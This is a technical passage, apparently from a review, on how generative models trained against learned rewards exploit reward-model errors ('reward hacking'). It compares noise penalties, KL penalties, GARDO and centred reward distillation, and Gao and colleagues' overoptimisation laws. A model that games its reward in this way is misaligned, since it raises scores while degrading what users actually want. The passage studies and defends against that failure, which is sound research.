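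A noise penalty steers the optimiser towards vectors that pass the test, but some of these may still produce rare images. The penalty can therefore make hacking harder to detect from the noise, even if it also makes hacking less common.

A noise test has to involve the generator to close this gap. For example, the brightness of the duck in M(z) is a function of z, so it is a valid statistic for testing the noise. If the user calibrates it on fresh noise with the prompt "black duck", a white duck will fail, even if its noise looks ordinary in every other way.

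Zhai and colleagues are therefore right that the usual noise penalties are not enough, although Proposition 1 doesn't prove it. The penalties fail because they don't measure what the generator does with the noise.

### What MIRA's penalty measures

MIRA's KL objective doesn't match its experiments. Once the optimiser has fixed the noise of every denoising step, z determines a single image, so p(x | z) has all its probability on that image. The KL divergence between two such distributions is zero if the images are identical and infinite otherwise, so the objective, taken literally, would rule out any change to the image.

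The objective does make sense if the user optimises only the starting latent and leaves the later noise random. In that case, the divergence between paths has a simple exact formula. The starting latent directly affects only the first denoising step. After that, both samplers follow the same rule, so the later steps add nothing. If the sampler's mean after the first step is μ(z) and its added noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence between paths is

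‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖² / (2σ²).

This is never negative, and it needs only one network evaluation for each starting latent.

MIRA's surrogate, by contrast, can be negative. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they measured to the finite number of samples. Sampling error can make an estimate of a KL divergence negative, but this surrogate can be negative even with unlimited samples. The algorithm computes S₀ on the path from z₀ and S on the path from z, so swapping the two noise vectors changes the sign of S₀ − S. Whenever S₀ and S differ, S₀ − S is therefore negative in one of the two directions. It can't be an upper bound on the KL divergence in that direction, because a KL divergence is never negative.

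S₀ is also constant during optimisation, so it has no effect on the gradient. The optimiser therefore maximises r + βS, and the effect depends on how the code computes the score. In the paper's derivation, the score at a step is −zₜ/σₜ, where zₜ is the noise added at that step. Then σₜ²‖s‖² equals ‖zₜ‖², and S is the total squared norm of the added noise. Maximising S would increase the noise's norm without limit and ruin the images.

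The published images look clean, so the code probably uses the network's estimate of the score, which is −ε/√(1 − αₜ) in the notation of the DDIM sampler. S is then a weighted sum of the squared norms of the network's noise estimates. Maximising S would discourage very smooth latents, where the network estimates little noise. This could explain why MIRA keeps feathers and fur visible where noise optimisation produces flat white areas. Measuring S on smooth and detailed images would test this inference.

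In either case, S is a single number that doesn't measure how much two images differ. A picture of a flower could have the same S as a picture of a fly, so the penalty wouldn't detect a change from one to the other.

Distance from the starting image, even if measured perfectly, does not show whether the result is in distribution. Replacing z₀ with a fresh draw would produce an ordinary sample that could be very far from the first image. If the starting image showed a duck with three legs, staying close to it would preserve the fault. A penalty on this distance suits a user who likes a particular picture and wants a slightly better version of it, but is unnecessary for a user who only wants a plausible black duck.

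### Rewards without a gradient

Zhai and colleagues also extend MIRA to rewards such as JPEG compressibility. The extension, MIRA-DPO, borrows from direct preference optimisation, a method of training models on choices between two outputs. It works as follows:

1. Draw two noise vectors and generate an image from each.
2. Compute both rewards, and call the image with the higher reward the winner and the other the loser.
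3. Compute D = S₀ − S for each image, using its own starting noise.
4. Take a gradient step on both noise vectors to increase D for the winner relative to D for the loser.
5. Repeat from the new noise vectors, and finally return the winner's noise.

MIRA's penalty reduces the drift D to keep the generated image close to its starting image. MIRA-DPO instead increases D for the winner. This is consistent with the derivation, because D stands for the reward in the theory of preference optimisation, but it means that MIRA-DPO doesn't keep the winner close to its starting image.

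The reward also has little influence on the result. It determines which noise vector wins, but each vector can only move in the direction that raises or lowers its own S. Unlike Tang and colleagues' method for such rewards, this method never estimates which changes would make the file smaller.

Zhai and colleagues illustrate MIRA-DPO with two prompts, "blue pig" and "yellow rabbit". Over 50 steps, the images became more compressible and the animals remained recognisable, while noise optimisation ended with an almost blank picture. MIRA-DPO's success here may be a coincidence of the chosen reward. Increasing D for the winner lowers its S, which probably makes the image smoother, and smooth images compress well. If that is the explanation, MIRA-DPO should fail when the reward favours large files, because it would still smooth whichever image won.

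## Penalising drift when the generator is retrained

A retrained generator still starts from ordinary Gaussian noise, so a penalty on the noise can't restrain it. Developers usually add a KL penalty to the training objective instead. If p is the pretrained distribution and q is the distribution of the retrained model's images, training maximises

average reward under q − β · KL(q‖p).

The coefficient β is the amount of reward needed to offset each nat of drift. The model barely learns if β is too high and hacks the reward if it is too low. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents hacking or only delays it.

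### The tilted distribution

The best possible q is the tilted distribution that particle methods also aim for, with β in place of α:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The identity used to prove this for particle methods also applies to retrained models, so p* is the unique optimum. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) shows the β = 1 case. No other distribution with the same average reward as p* has a smaller KL divergence from the pretrained one, because it would then score higher than p* on the objective.

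The objective also limits the drift of a model that hasn't reached the optimum. The pretrained model has no drift, so its objective equals its average reward. Any retrained model that scores higher on the objective must satisfy

KL(q‖p) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β.

For example, a model that raises its average reward from 0.63 to 0.95 at β = 0.04 has drifted by at most 8 nats. For the same gain at β = 0.01, the limit is 32 nats.

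### What the penalty allows

The tilted distribution p*(x) has p(x) as a factor, so it gives zero probability to anything the pretrained model could never produce. This excludes very little, because the pretrained model gives at least a tiny probability to every image near one that its sampler can reach.

The penalty therefore has to work by making rare images expensive. He and colleagues compare two images under the tilted distribution:

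p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = p(x₁)/p(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

The same formula applies to whole regions of similar images if the reward is roughly constant within each. Suppose the pretrained model produces white ducks a million times less often than black ones. The tilted distribution produces more white ducks than black ones once their reward advantage exceeds β · log 10⁶ ≈ 13.8β. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, this is impossible at β = 0.1, because the advantage would have to exceed 1.38. The threshold falls to about 0.55 at β = 0.04 and 0.14 at β = 0.01.

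The formula treats errors in the reward model the same way as real advantages. A KL penalty gives the least protection where those errors are large compared with β, so it is weakest when they have heavy tails.

It also can't discourage a shortcut that the pretrained model already uses often. Suppose 10% of its images contain the requested objects in a full scene, 20% contain them on a bare background, and 70% are wrong. If the reward only checks for the objects, both kinds of correct image score 1, so the tilted distribution keeps them in the ratio 1:2 at every β. As β falls, the share of bare backgrounds rises from 20% towards 67%.

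### Measuring the divergence along the sampling path

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between the two models' images directly. As *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) explains for a generator of crystal structures, the probability of a finished sample is a sum over all the paths that could have led to it, and this sum has no closed form. Most methods therefore penalise the divergence between whole denoising paths, which splits into one term per step:

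1. Run the retrained model's stochastic sampler and save the latent xₜ at every step.
2. Give each saved xₜ to both networks and compute the mean of the next latent under each, μ and μ_pre.
3. Compute the step's divergence. Both networks add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σₜ, so it is ‖μ − μ_pre‖²/(2σₜ²).
4. Add up the steps and average over many paths.

The starting noise adds nothing, because both models draw it from the same Gaussian.

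Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are flow models. They mix image and noise as xₜ = (1 − t) · image + t · noise, and the network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the image. They normally sample without fresh noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, convert the sampler into a stochastic one with noise level σₜ = a · √(t/(1 − t)), where the user chooses a. With this σₜ, their formula for the divergence of a step of length Δt simplifies to

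(Δt/2) · ((1 − t)/t) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ‖v − v_pre‖².

A very small change in the network can produce a large divergence. Suppose the two velocities differ by 0.05 in each of 16,384 components, halfway through sampling, with Δt = 0.1 and noise level a = 1. The divergence of this step alone is 4.6 nats. At a = 0.1, it is 207 nats for the same networks and latent. A value of β that works at one noise level may therefore fail at another.

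The path divergence is at least as large as the divergence of the images, by the data-processing inequality. The gap is the average divergence between the two models' paths to the same image. A penalty on the path therefore also penalises the model for reaching an ordinary image by an unusual route, which does the user no harm.

### Why fixed starting noise biases the result

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, prove that a path penalty usually leads to the wrong distribution. The retrained model can change its denoising steps but not the distribution of its starting noise x_T. It can only tilt the images that develop from each x_T separately, so the optimum is

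p(x_T, x₀) · exp(r(x₀)/β) / Z(x_T),

where Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r/β) over the images that can develop from x_T. The tilted distribution needs one Z for all starting noise.

Suppose half of all starting noise leads to a good image 90% of the time, and the other half only 10% of the time. Good images have a reward of 1 and bad ones 0, and β is 0.455, so that exp(1/β) = 9. The pretrained model succeeds 50% of the time, and the tilted distribution would succeed 90% of the time. But if the model has to tilt each half separately, the success rates become 98.8% and 50%, which average 74%. The path divergence is 0.29 nats, while the divergence computed from just the proportions of good and bad images is 0.12 nats.

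A user who wants 90% anyway has to lower β to about 0.28. Retraining then multiplies the weight of good images relative to bad ones from the same starting noise by 37 instead of 9. Any errors in the reward model gain the same extra weight.

In the extreme case of a deterministic sampler, each x_T leads to exactly one image, so retraining changes nothing under Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' formula.

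Their solution is a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much noise during sampling that the finished image no longer depends on x_T. Z(x_T) is then the same for every x_T, so the bias disappears. In the example, every starting noise would lead to a good image 50% of the time before retraining and 90% afterwards.

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) gives the general condition for such a schedule. In Flow-GRPO's notation, the condition is a = √2, which also minimises the factor (a/2 + 1/a)² in the step divergence. The older DDPM sampler also meets the condition in the limit of many small steps. This may explain an apparent conflict with *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which states that path and output penalties have the same optimum. Both results can be right if the sampler's output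 is independent of its starting noise.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also replace reinforcement learning with regression. Their algorithm carries the reward gradient backwards along each sampled path and trains the network's correction to match it. It leaves out terms that vanish at the optimum to save computation. They report that the images follow prompts better and score higher on preference models not used in training, while staying varied.

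Other researchers adjust the starting noise instead. According to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, Uehara and colleagues train a second generative model to produce the best noise distribution. Eyring and colleagues freeze a one-step generator and use a hypernetwork to correct its noise.

### From DDPO to Flow-GRPO

The first reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models did little to limit drift. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the final image, with no penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution. *DPOK* (2023) added a KL penalty and also tested penalties in supervised training, where each image counts in proportion to its reward. One of these adds a constant to every reward. An image with a reward of 1 normally counts ten times as much as one with 0.1, but only 1.8 times as much after adding 1 to both. *PRDP* (2024) turned the problem into predicting the difference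 between two images' rewards from the change in the model's probabilities for them.

Flow-GRPO brought a method from language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to flow models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. One training step works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for the same prompt, saving their denoising paths. He and colleagues use 24 images per group.
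2. Compute each image's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
3. Change the network so that the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the change.
4. Subtract β times the divergence of each step from the pretrained model.

To save time, Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps during training and 40 for evaluation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they raised GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% and the accuracy of text in images from 59% to 92%. They chose β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant throughout training.

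When they trained on PickScore without a penalty, their measures of image quality didn't fall, but the images became much more alike.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 2 can weaken the penalty. If s is the standard deviation of a group's rewards, dividing by s is roughly the same as keeping the raw reward and multiplying β by s. When all 24 images score nearly the same, s is tiny, so the penalty is almost negligible next to reward differences that may be pure noise.

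He and colleagues tested GRPO without this division. With GenEval as the reward and no KL penalty, the preference score HPSv3 rose from 6.73 to 6.91, while GenEval accuracy was almost unchanged at 0.94 instead of 0.95. The pretrained model scored 9.70 on HPSv3, so removing the division recovered only a small part of the drop. These runs don't measure how much the division weakens a KL penalty, because they didn't use one.

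### Penalising only doubtful samples

A fixed penalty also slows legitimate learning. The table gives accuracy after 2,000 steps in He and colleagues' counting test, in which the models trained only on one to nine objects.

| Model | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
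| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The run with β = 0.04 was probably far from its optimum. In Flow-GRPO's counting reward, drawing eight objects instead of nine lowers the reward by 1/9 of a point. At β = 0.04, the tilted distribution would therefore multiply the odds of a correct picture by at least exp(0.111/0.04) ≈ 16 and raise accuracy from 28% to about 86%. The run reached only 41%, so either slow training or a penalty stronger in practice than the nominal β must explain the gap.

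GARDO is designed to keep the protection without the delay. It penalises only the images with the largest disagreement among rewards, initially the top 10% of each batch. This percentage grows by a tenth when the average disagreement exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. In practice, it stayed at around 10%.

GARDO also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest. On the GenEval task, removing this term lowered the HPSv3 score from 9.27 to 8.61, while accuracy stayed at 0.95. A substantial part of GARDO's result therefore comes from rewarding variety rather than from the selective penalty.

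GARDO penalises drift from a reference model, which it replaces with the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds a threshold, and at least every 100 gradient steps. Replacing the reference stops the penalty from growing until it halts progress, but also removes any fixed limit on the total drift.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, calculate what happens if training reaches its optimum before each replacement. Every round multiplies the distribution by exp(r/β) again, so after K rounds the result is

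p(x) · exp(K · r(x)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution for β/K. GARDO replaces its reference at least 20 times in 2,000 steps, which would reduce the effective β from 0.04 to 0.002 or less if every round reached its optimum. The rounds are much too short for that, so the real effect is smaller, but small movements still accumulate. If a Gaussian's mean moves the same distance in the same direction each round, and each move adds a divergence of 1 nat from that round's reference, the divergence from the original after ten rounds is 100 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the distance.

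GARDO's protection must therefore come mainly from choosing the right samples to penalise and from rewarding variety. The main results in He et al. don't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of the moving reference. Testing the selective penalty with the original model as a permanent reference would be useful.

### Centred reward distillation

Zhu and colleagues use a moving reference for learning but add a separate penalty that ties the model to the pretrained one. Their method, centred reward distillation, starts by solving the definition of the tilted distribution for the reward:

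r(x) = β · log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β · log Z.

A network that learned the correct log-ratio for every image would produce the tilted distribution. The log-ratio depends on Z, which we can't compute, but Z is the same for all images of one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the group's average from both sides. Training then makes the centred log-ratios match the centred rewards. For example, if three images have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, the ratio of the first image's probability to the third's should grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

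The log-ratio of a diffusion model is also intractable, so Zhu and colleagues estimate it. They add noise to a finished image and compare how accurately the current network and the reference predict the velocity. If the current network is more accurate, it probably assigns the image a higher likelihood than the reference does. The estimate doesn't need saved denoising paths, so training is faster than with Flow-GRPO.

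The separate penalty is a multiple of ‖v − v_pre‖², with two changes to the usual design. One is that the pretrained velocity v_pre includes classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the prompt's effect on the network's prediction. The pretrained model's images are much worse without guidance, so a penalty based on the unguided velocity would pull the retrained model towards poor images.

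The second change multiplies the penalty for each image by its reward. With a base strength of 0.1, the penalty strength is 0.02 for an image with a text accuracy of 0.2, and 0.095 for an image with a text accuracy of 0.95. The model can therefore move quickly away from failures but has to stay close to the pretrained model where it already succeeds. Zhu and colleagues report that this made training faster with very little loss of quality.

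The penalty weights all noise levels equally, whereas the path divergence has the factor (1 − t)/t, which grows towards the end of sampling. Compared with a true KL penalty, it therefore penalises drift relatively lightly in the last steps, which determine fine texture. Images from these models would be worth checking for artifacts in small details.

The table compares methods at similar rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It includes DiffusionNFT, another method that trains on newly noised images and uses a moving reference.

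| Model and task | Reward | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| Centred reward distillation, GenEval | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL, GenEval | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Centred reward distillation, text | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |
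| Flow-GRPO with KL, text | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

On the GenEval task, centred reward distillation clearly beat DiffusionNFT on quality at almost the same accuracy. Compared with the older Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, it had no clear advantage in quality, and its main benefit is speed. On the text task, where these two methods had the same accuracy, Flow-GRPO had a higher ImageReward and their other scores were nearly the same.

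DiffusionNFT had an ImageReward of −0.81 on the text task, but part of its shortfall against centred reward distillation may come from optimising further, since its text accuracy was 0.97 against 0.92.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how fast their own moving reference followed the current model. A fast reference sped up learning, but the drift from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. This supports their calculation that repeated updates accumulate drift.

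### Changing the direction of the penalty

All the penalties so far use the reverse KL, KL(q‖p), which averages over the retrained model's images. It is infinite if the retrained model produces anything that the pretrained model can't, but stays small if the retrained model stops producing a whole category of images. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the pretrained model's images, so it heavily penalises losing a category but only lightly penalises occasional images that the pretrained model can't produce.

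If a model drops one of two equally common kinds of picture, the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, as in the earlier example, but the forward KL is infinite. If the model keeps both kinds in equal proportion but 10% of its images are of an entirely new kind, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 nats.

The forward KL is easy to add to training. Up to a constant, it is the average of −log q(x) over the original images, and the usual denoising loss is a bound on this average. The user can therefore keep training on real images while optimising the reward. *Data-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, measuring the forward KL from a dataset instead of from the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues recommend it to preserve variety in their own method.

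Using a dataset of real photographs as the reference also discourages faults that the pretrained model already has, such as malformed hands. A penalty on drift from the pretrained model would preserve those faults even if it worked perfectly.

But the forward KL offers little protection against rare, high-scoring images. Maximising the average reward minus β · KL(p‖q) leads, when an ordinary density solves the problem, to

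q(x) = β · p(x) / (c − r(x)),

where the constant c is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. If some image outside the dataset has a reward above this c, the optimum puts part of its probability there instead. The cost of moving 10% of the probability to such images is only 0.11β. A transformation of the reward can change this optimum, so the calculation applies only to the plain objective. A user whose main worry is white ducks would still do well to combine both penalties.

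*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) directly compared the two directions of the KL penalty on control tasks, using diffusion models trained to choose a simulated robot's movements. On a door-opening task, the paper's measure of improvement was 40.0 with the forward KL, 21.7 with the reverse KL and −42.1 without a penalty. The training used preferences between recorded movements, so the result may not carry over to image rewards.

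*Reward-Instruct* (2025) penalises changes in the network's weights instead. This needs no second network evaluation, but the size of these changes is only a rough guide to drift, because some weights hardly affect the images, while small changes to others may affect all of them.

### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* is the clearest statement of the sceptical view that a KL penalty mainly delays reward hacking. Liu and colleagues instead claim that a penalised model trained for longer can match the reward of an unpenalised one while preserving image quality, so the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early.

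Deciding between these claims requires comparing runs at equal reward. The table lists the published pairs of runs with and without a fixed KL penalty. In each cell, the value without the penalty comes first. For GRPO, both runs omit division by the standard deviation.

| Method and task | Source | Reward | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | Zhu and colleagues | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.44 → 1.03 | 21.16 → 22.37 |
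| Flow-GRPO, text | Zhu and colleagues | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.58 → 0.95 | 21.79 → 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | He and colleagues | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 21.85 → 21.96 |
| GRPO, GenEval | He and colleagues | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.97 | 22.06 → 22.50 |
| GRPO, text | He and colleagues | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.90 | 22.05 → 22.45 |

The two Flow-GRPO pairs are fair comparisons, and the model trained with the penalty did better in both. On the GenEval task, its ImageReward was 0.59 higher at the same accuracy. The tables don't report variation between training runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise. If the penalty only delayed hacking, the two models should have had similar ImageReward scores.

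The two GRPO pairs can't settle the question, because the penalised models had earned much less reward. They do support the conclusion that He and colleagues draw from them, that a fixed penalty slows learning.

The DiffusionNFT pair gives some support to both sides. The penalised model trained for 1,200 steps and the unpenalised one for 400, and their accuracies differ by 0.04. HPSv3 was 10.04 with the penalty and 5.66 without it, a gap too large for the difference in accuracy to explain easily. But between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalised run, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.90 while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and Aesthetic Score from 4.87 to 4.55. Quality was still falling as the reward rose, so the penalty had reduced the hacking without stopping it.

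On GenEval, GARDO beat the unpenalised GRPO run at equal reward. But the corresponding fixed-penalty run stopped at 0.81, so the comparison can't show that GARDO beats a fixed-penalty run trained for long enough.

The sceptical claim has less evidence. *Explicit Critic Guidance* describes similar faults at comparable rewards but doesn't give the value of β, the rewards it compared or any held-out scores for these runs. Its observation could still be correct for its setting, for two reasons.

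One is the choice of reference. All the experiments in that paper switch off classifier-free guidance, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with a GenEval accuracy of 0.20, compared with 0.63 in Flow-GRPO's experiments. If the reference was this unguided model, the penalty pulled the images towards a distribution in which most images did not match their prompts. Zhu and colleagues made their change to the reference for this reason.

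The other is the kind of fault. The paper's main example is missing or simplified backgrounds, which the unguided model may already produce often. As the bare-background example showed, a KL penalty doesn't change the proportions among images with the same reward. It would much more strongly discourage a fault that the pretrained model almost never shows, such as a white duck for the prompt "black duck".

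Theory also gives a reason to expect prevention, up to a point. With a fixed reference, the objective has a fixed optimum, and the drift can't exceed the gain in reward divided by β, however long training lasts. This limit disappears if the reference moves and there is no other anchor, in which case the penalty only slows the drift. Even with a fixed reference, if β is low compared with the reward's errors, the model will stop drifting only after it has learned to exploit them.

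The evidence supports, at most, the claim that a fixed penalty can reduce hacking at equal reward on checkable tasks such as counting objects and writing text. A decisive test would be to train several penalised runs until their rewards stop rising, then compare each with an unpenalised checkpoint at the same reward.

*Explicit Critic Guidance* recommends training on several rewards instead. Adding a preference score to GenEval gave richer scenes, but according to the paper, shortcuts can still take over if training lasts long enough. GenEval accuracy was also lower with several rewards. It reached 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward and 0.92 when the model also optimised the CLIP score and HPSv2.1. Several rewards and a KL penalty address different weaknesses, so they can be used together.

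### Choosing β

A user can estimate a starting value for β from the drift that the task requires. Raising a success rate from 63% to 95% requires a divergence of at least 0.29 nats, and raising it from 1% to 95% requires at least about 4.2 nats. A limit of 5 nats is therefore enough for most prompts. If the expected gain in reward is 0.32, setting β = 0.32/5 ≈ 0.06 guarantees that the average divergence stays within this limit, provided that retraining improves the objective.

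The guarantee depends on the penalty's units. If the code averages the squared differences over 16,384 latent components instead of summing them, the same β gives a penalty 16,384 times weaker. GARDO's threshold for replacing the reference is 10⁻⁴, which would be a negligible drift in nats, so the threshold probably applies to an average of this kind. It is best to record the path divergence in nats during training, whatever units the penalty uses.

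It is also possible to preview the tilted distribution before any retraining:

1. Generate 1,000 images for a prompt with the pretrained model and compute their rewards.
2. Give each image a weight of exp(r/β).
3. Compute the weighted averages of some held-out metrics, and look at the images with the highest weights.

If the held-out metrics fall or the top images share a fault, the retrained model will probably have the same problem. The preview works only for moderate drift. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2β, the target is 2 nats from the pretrained model, and the 1,000 weighted images are only about as informative as 18 ordinary ones. Stronger tilts depend on images that the pretrained model is very unlikely to draw.

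A value of β that works for one generator or reward rarely works for another. Jena and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that SDXL and Stable Diffusion v1.4 needed values 100 times apart. Each run took 32 hours of computation on an H100 graphics card, so testing five values would take 160 hours. Even on a single generator, Zhu and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.1 for text, 0.08 for GenEval and 0.01 for a combination of rewards.

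Lowering β in stages can save some of this computation. The optimum depends on the reference and on β, but not on where training starts. A user can therefore begin with a high β, train until the reward levels off, save the model and continue training with β reduced by a factor of three. Repeating this gives a series of models with increasing reward and drift, and the user can stop when a held-out metric falls too far. The reference must remain the original model throughout, sampled with the guidance the user normally applies.

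If the first model to reach a high enough reward already produces images of too low quality, lowering β further won't help. The reward is then higher for images with a fault that the penalty can't remove, and the user needs a better reward, an additional reward or real images of the kind the model should produce.

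## Text, proteins and molecules

Nobody can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given image. For most language models, the same calculation takes one pass through the network. These models are autoregressive: they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and give every possible next token a probability. The log-likelihood of a whole text y is the sum over its tokens:

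log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

A KL penalty is easier to apply to language models than to diffusion models. The sequence of tokens is both the path and the finished text, so the path divergence equals the divergence of the outputs. There is also no starting noise to bias the optimum. To estimate KL(q‖p), developers sample texts y from the retrained model q and average log q(y) − log p(y), where p is the pretrained model.

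### A likelihood bonus and a KL penalty

With an exact likelihood, it is tempting to keep text ordinary by simply adding β · log p(y) to its reward. The KL penalty contains this bonus and one further term:

−β · KL(q‖p) = β · average of log p(y) + β · H(q).

H(q) is the entropy, the average of −log q(y), which is high when the model's texts are varied. Without the entropy term, the model would maximise the objective by always writing the single text with the highest r(y) + β · log p(y). That text is often repetitive, because language models tend to assign a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Like the all-zero noise vector, it has a high density without being typical.

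Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt, and β = 1.

| Answer | Pretrained probability | Reward | Reward plus log-likelihood | Probability with the bonus | Probability with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated phrase | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 1 | 0.39 |
| A plain answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.35 |
| A detailed answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.11 | 0 | 0.26 |

Before optimisation, the pretrained model has an average reward of 0.22. Optimising with the bonus lowers this to 0, while optimising with the KL penalty raises it to 0.27.

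With the KL penalty, training subtracts β · (log q(y) − log p(y)) from each reward. If the model always wrote the repeated phrase, log q would be 0 and the penalty would be 0.69, so other answers would have higher adjusted rewards. At the probabilities in the last column, all three answers have the same adjusted reward, about 0.245, so training no longer changes the probabilities.

The bonus is more harmful in longer texts. If a repetitive text of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9 per token and an ordinary text of the same length has 0.3, their log-likelihoods differ by 110 nats. Even at β = 0.01, the bonus gives the repetitive text an advantage of 1.1 points.

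The KL penalty also has a drawback. In the example, the repeated phrase remains the most common answer because the pretrained model gave it a high probability. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the pretrained model produces a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, the tilted distribution still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 reduces this to 31%, but raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.0 nats.

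With only two answers, dividing β by three would have the same effect. With more answers, the best reward in their analysis gives 0 to every answer below a threshold and a fixed maximum to every answer above it, with a separate threshold for each prompt. This result assumes that the reward measures the user's preferences correctly. If the reward model is wrong about an answer near the threshold, the same rule turns a small error into the largest possible one.

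### Measuring overoptimisation

To find the point at which optimisation starts to do harm, researchers have to compare the reward with what people actually want, which takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by letting a large reward model stand in for the people. Their experiments established the method that later studies of text still use:

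1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its scores as the truth. They call it the gold reward model.
2. Generate pairs of answers to the same prompt, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for validation.
3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. These are the proxies.
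4. Optimise a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and record the gold score at each stage.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL(q‖p), two simple curves fit the gold score, measured from its starting level:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

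Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to N = 60,000. The formula also fit the new results, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they already had.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

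Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimised, since a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. The relation between proxy and gold scores was more similar across the two methods.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed. Among answers with a given proxy score, the expected gold score then rises by

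variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of error)

for each extra point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of every point is real. Optimisation becomes less rewarding than it looks, but it never does harm.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Learned image rewards fail in the same way on unusual images.

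They also trained with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

This can be consistent with the Flow-GRPO results on images, where a penalised model had better held-out scores at the same reward, because the two comparisons hold different things equal. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalised model drifts less to reach a given proxy score. If both models are past the peak, less drift means a higher gold score. The penalised model can therefore have a higher gold score at equal proxy reward even though both models can reach the same best gold score.

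Collecting new labels during training may help more. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers trained a new proxy after each of k equal stretches of d. Replacing d by d/k in the curve for reinforcement learning and adding up the stretches gives

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

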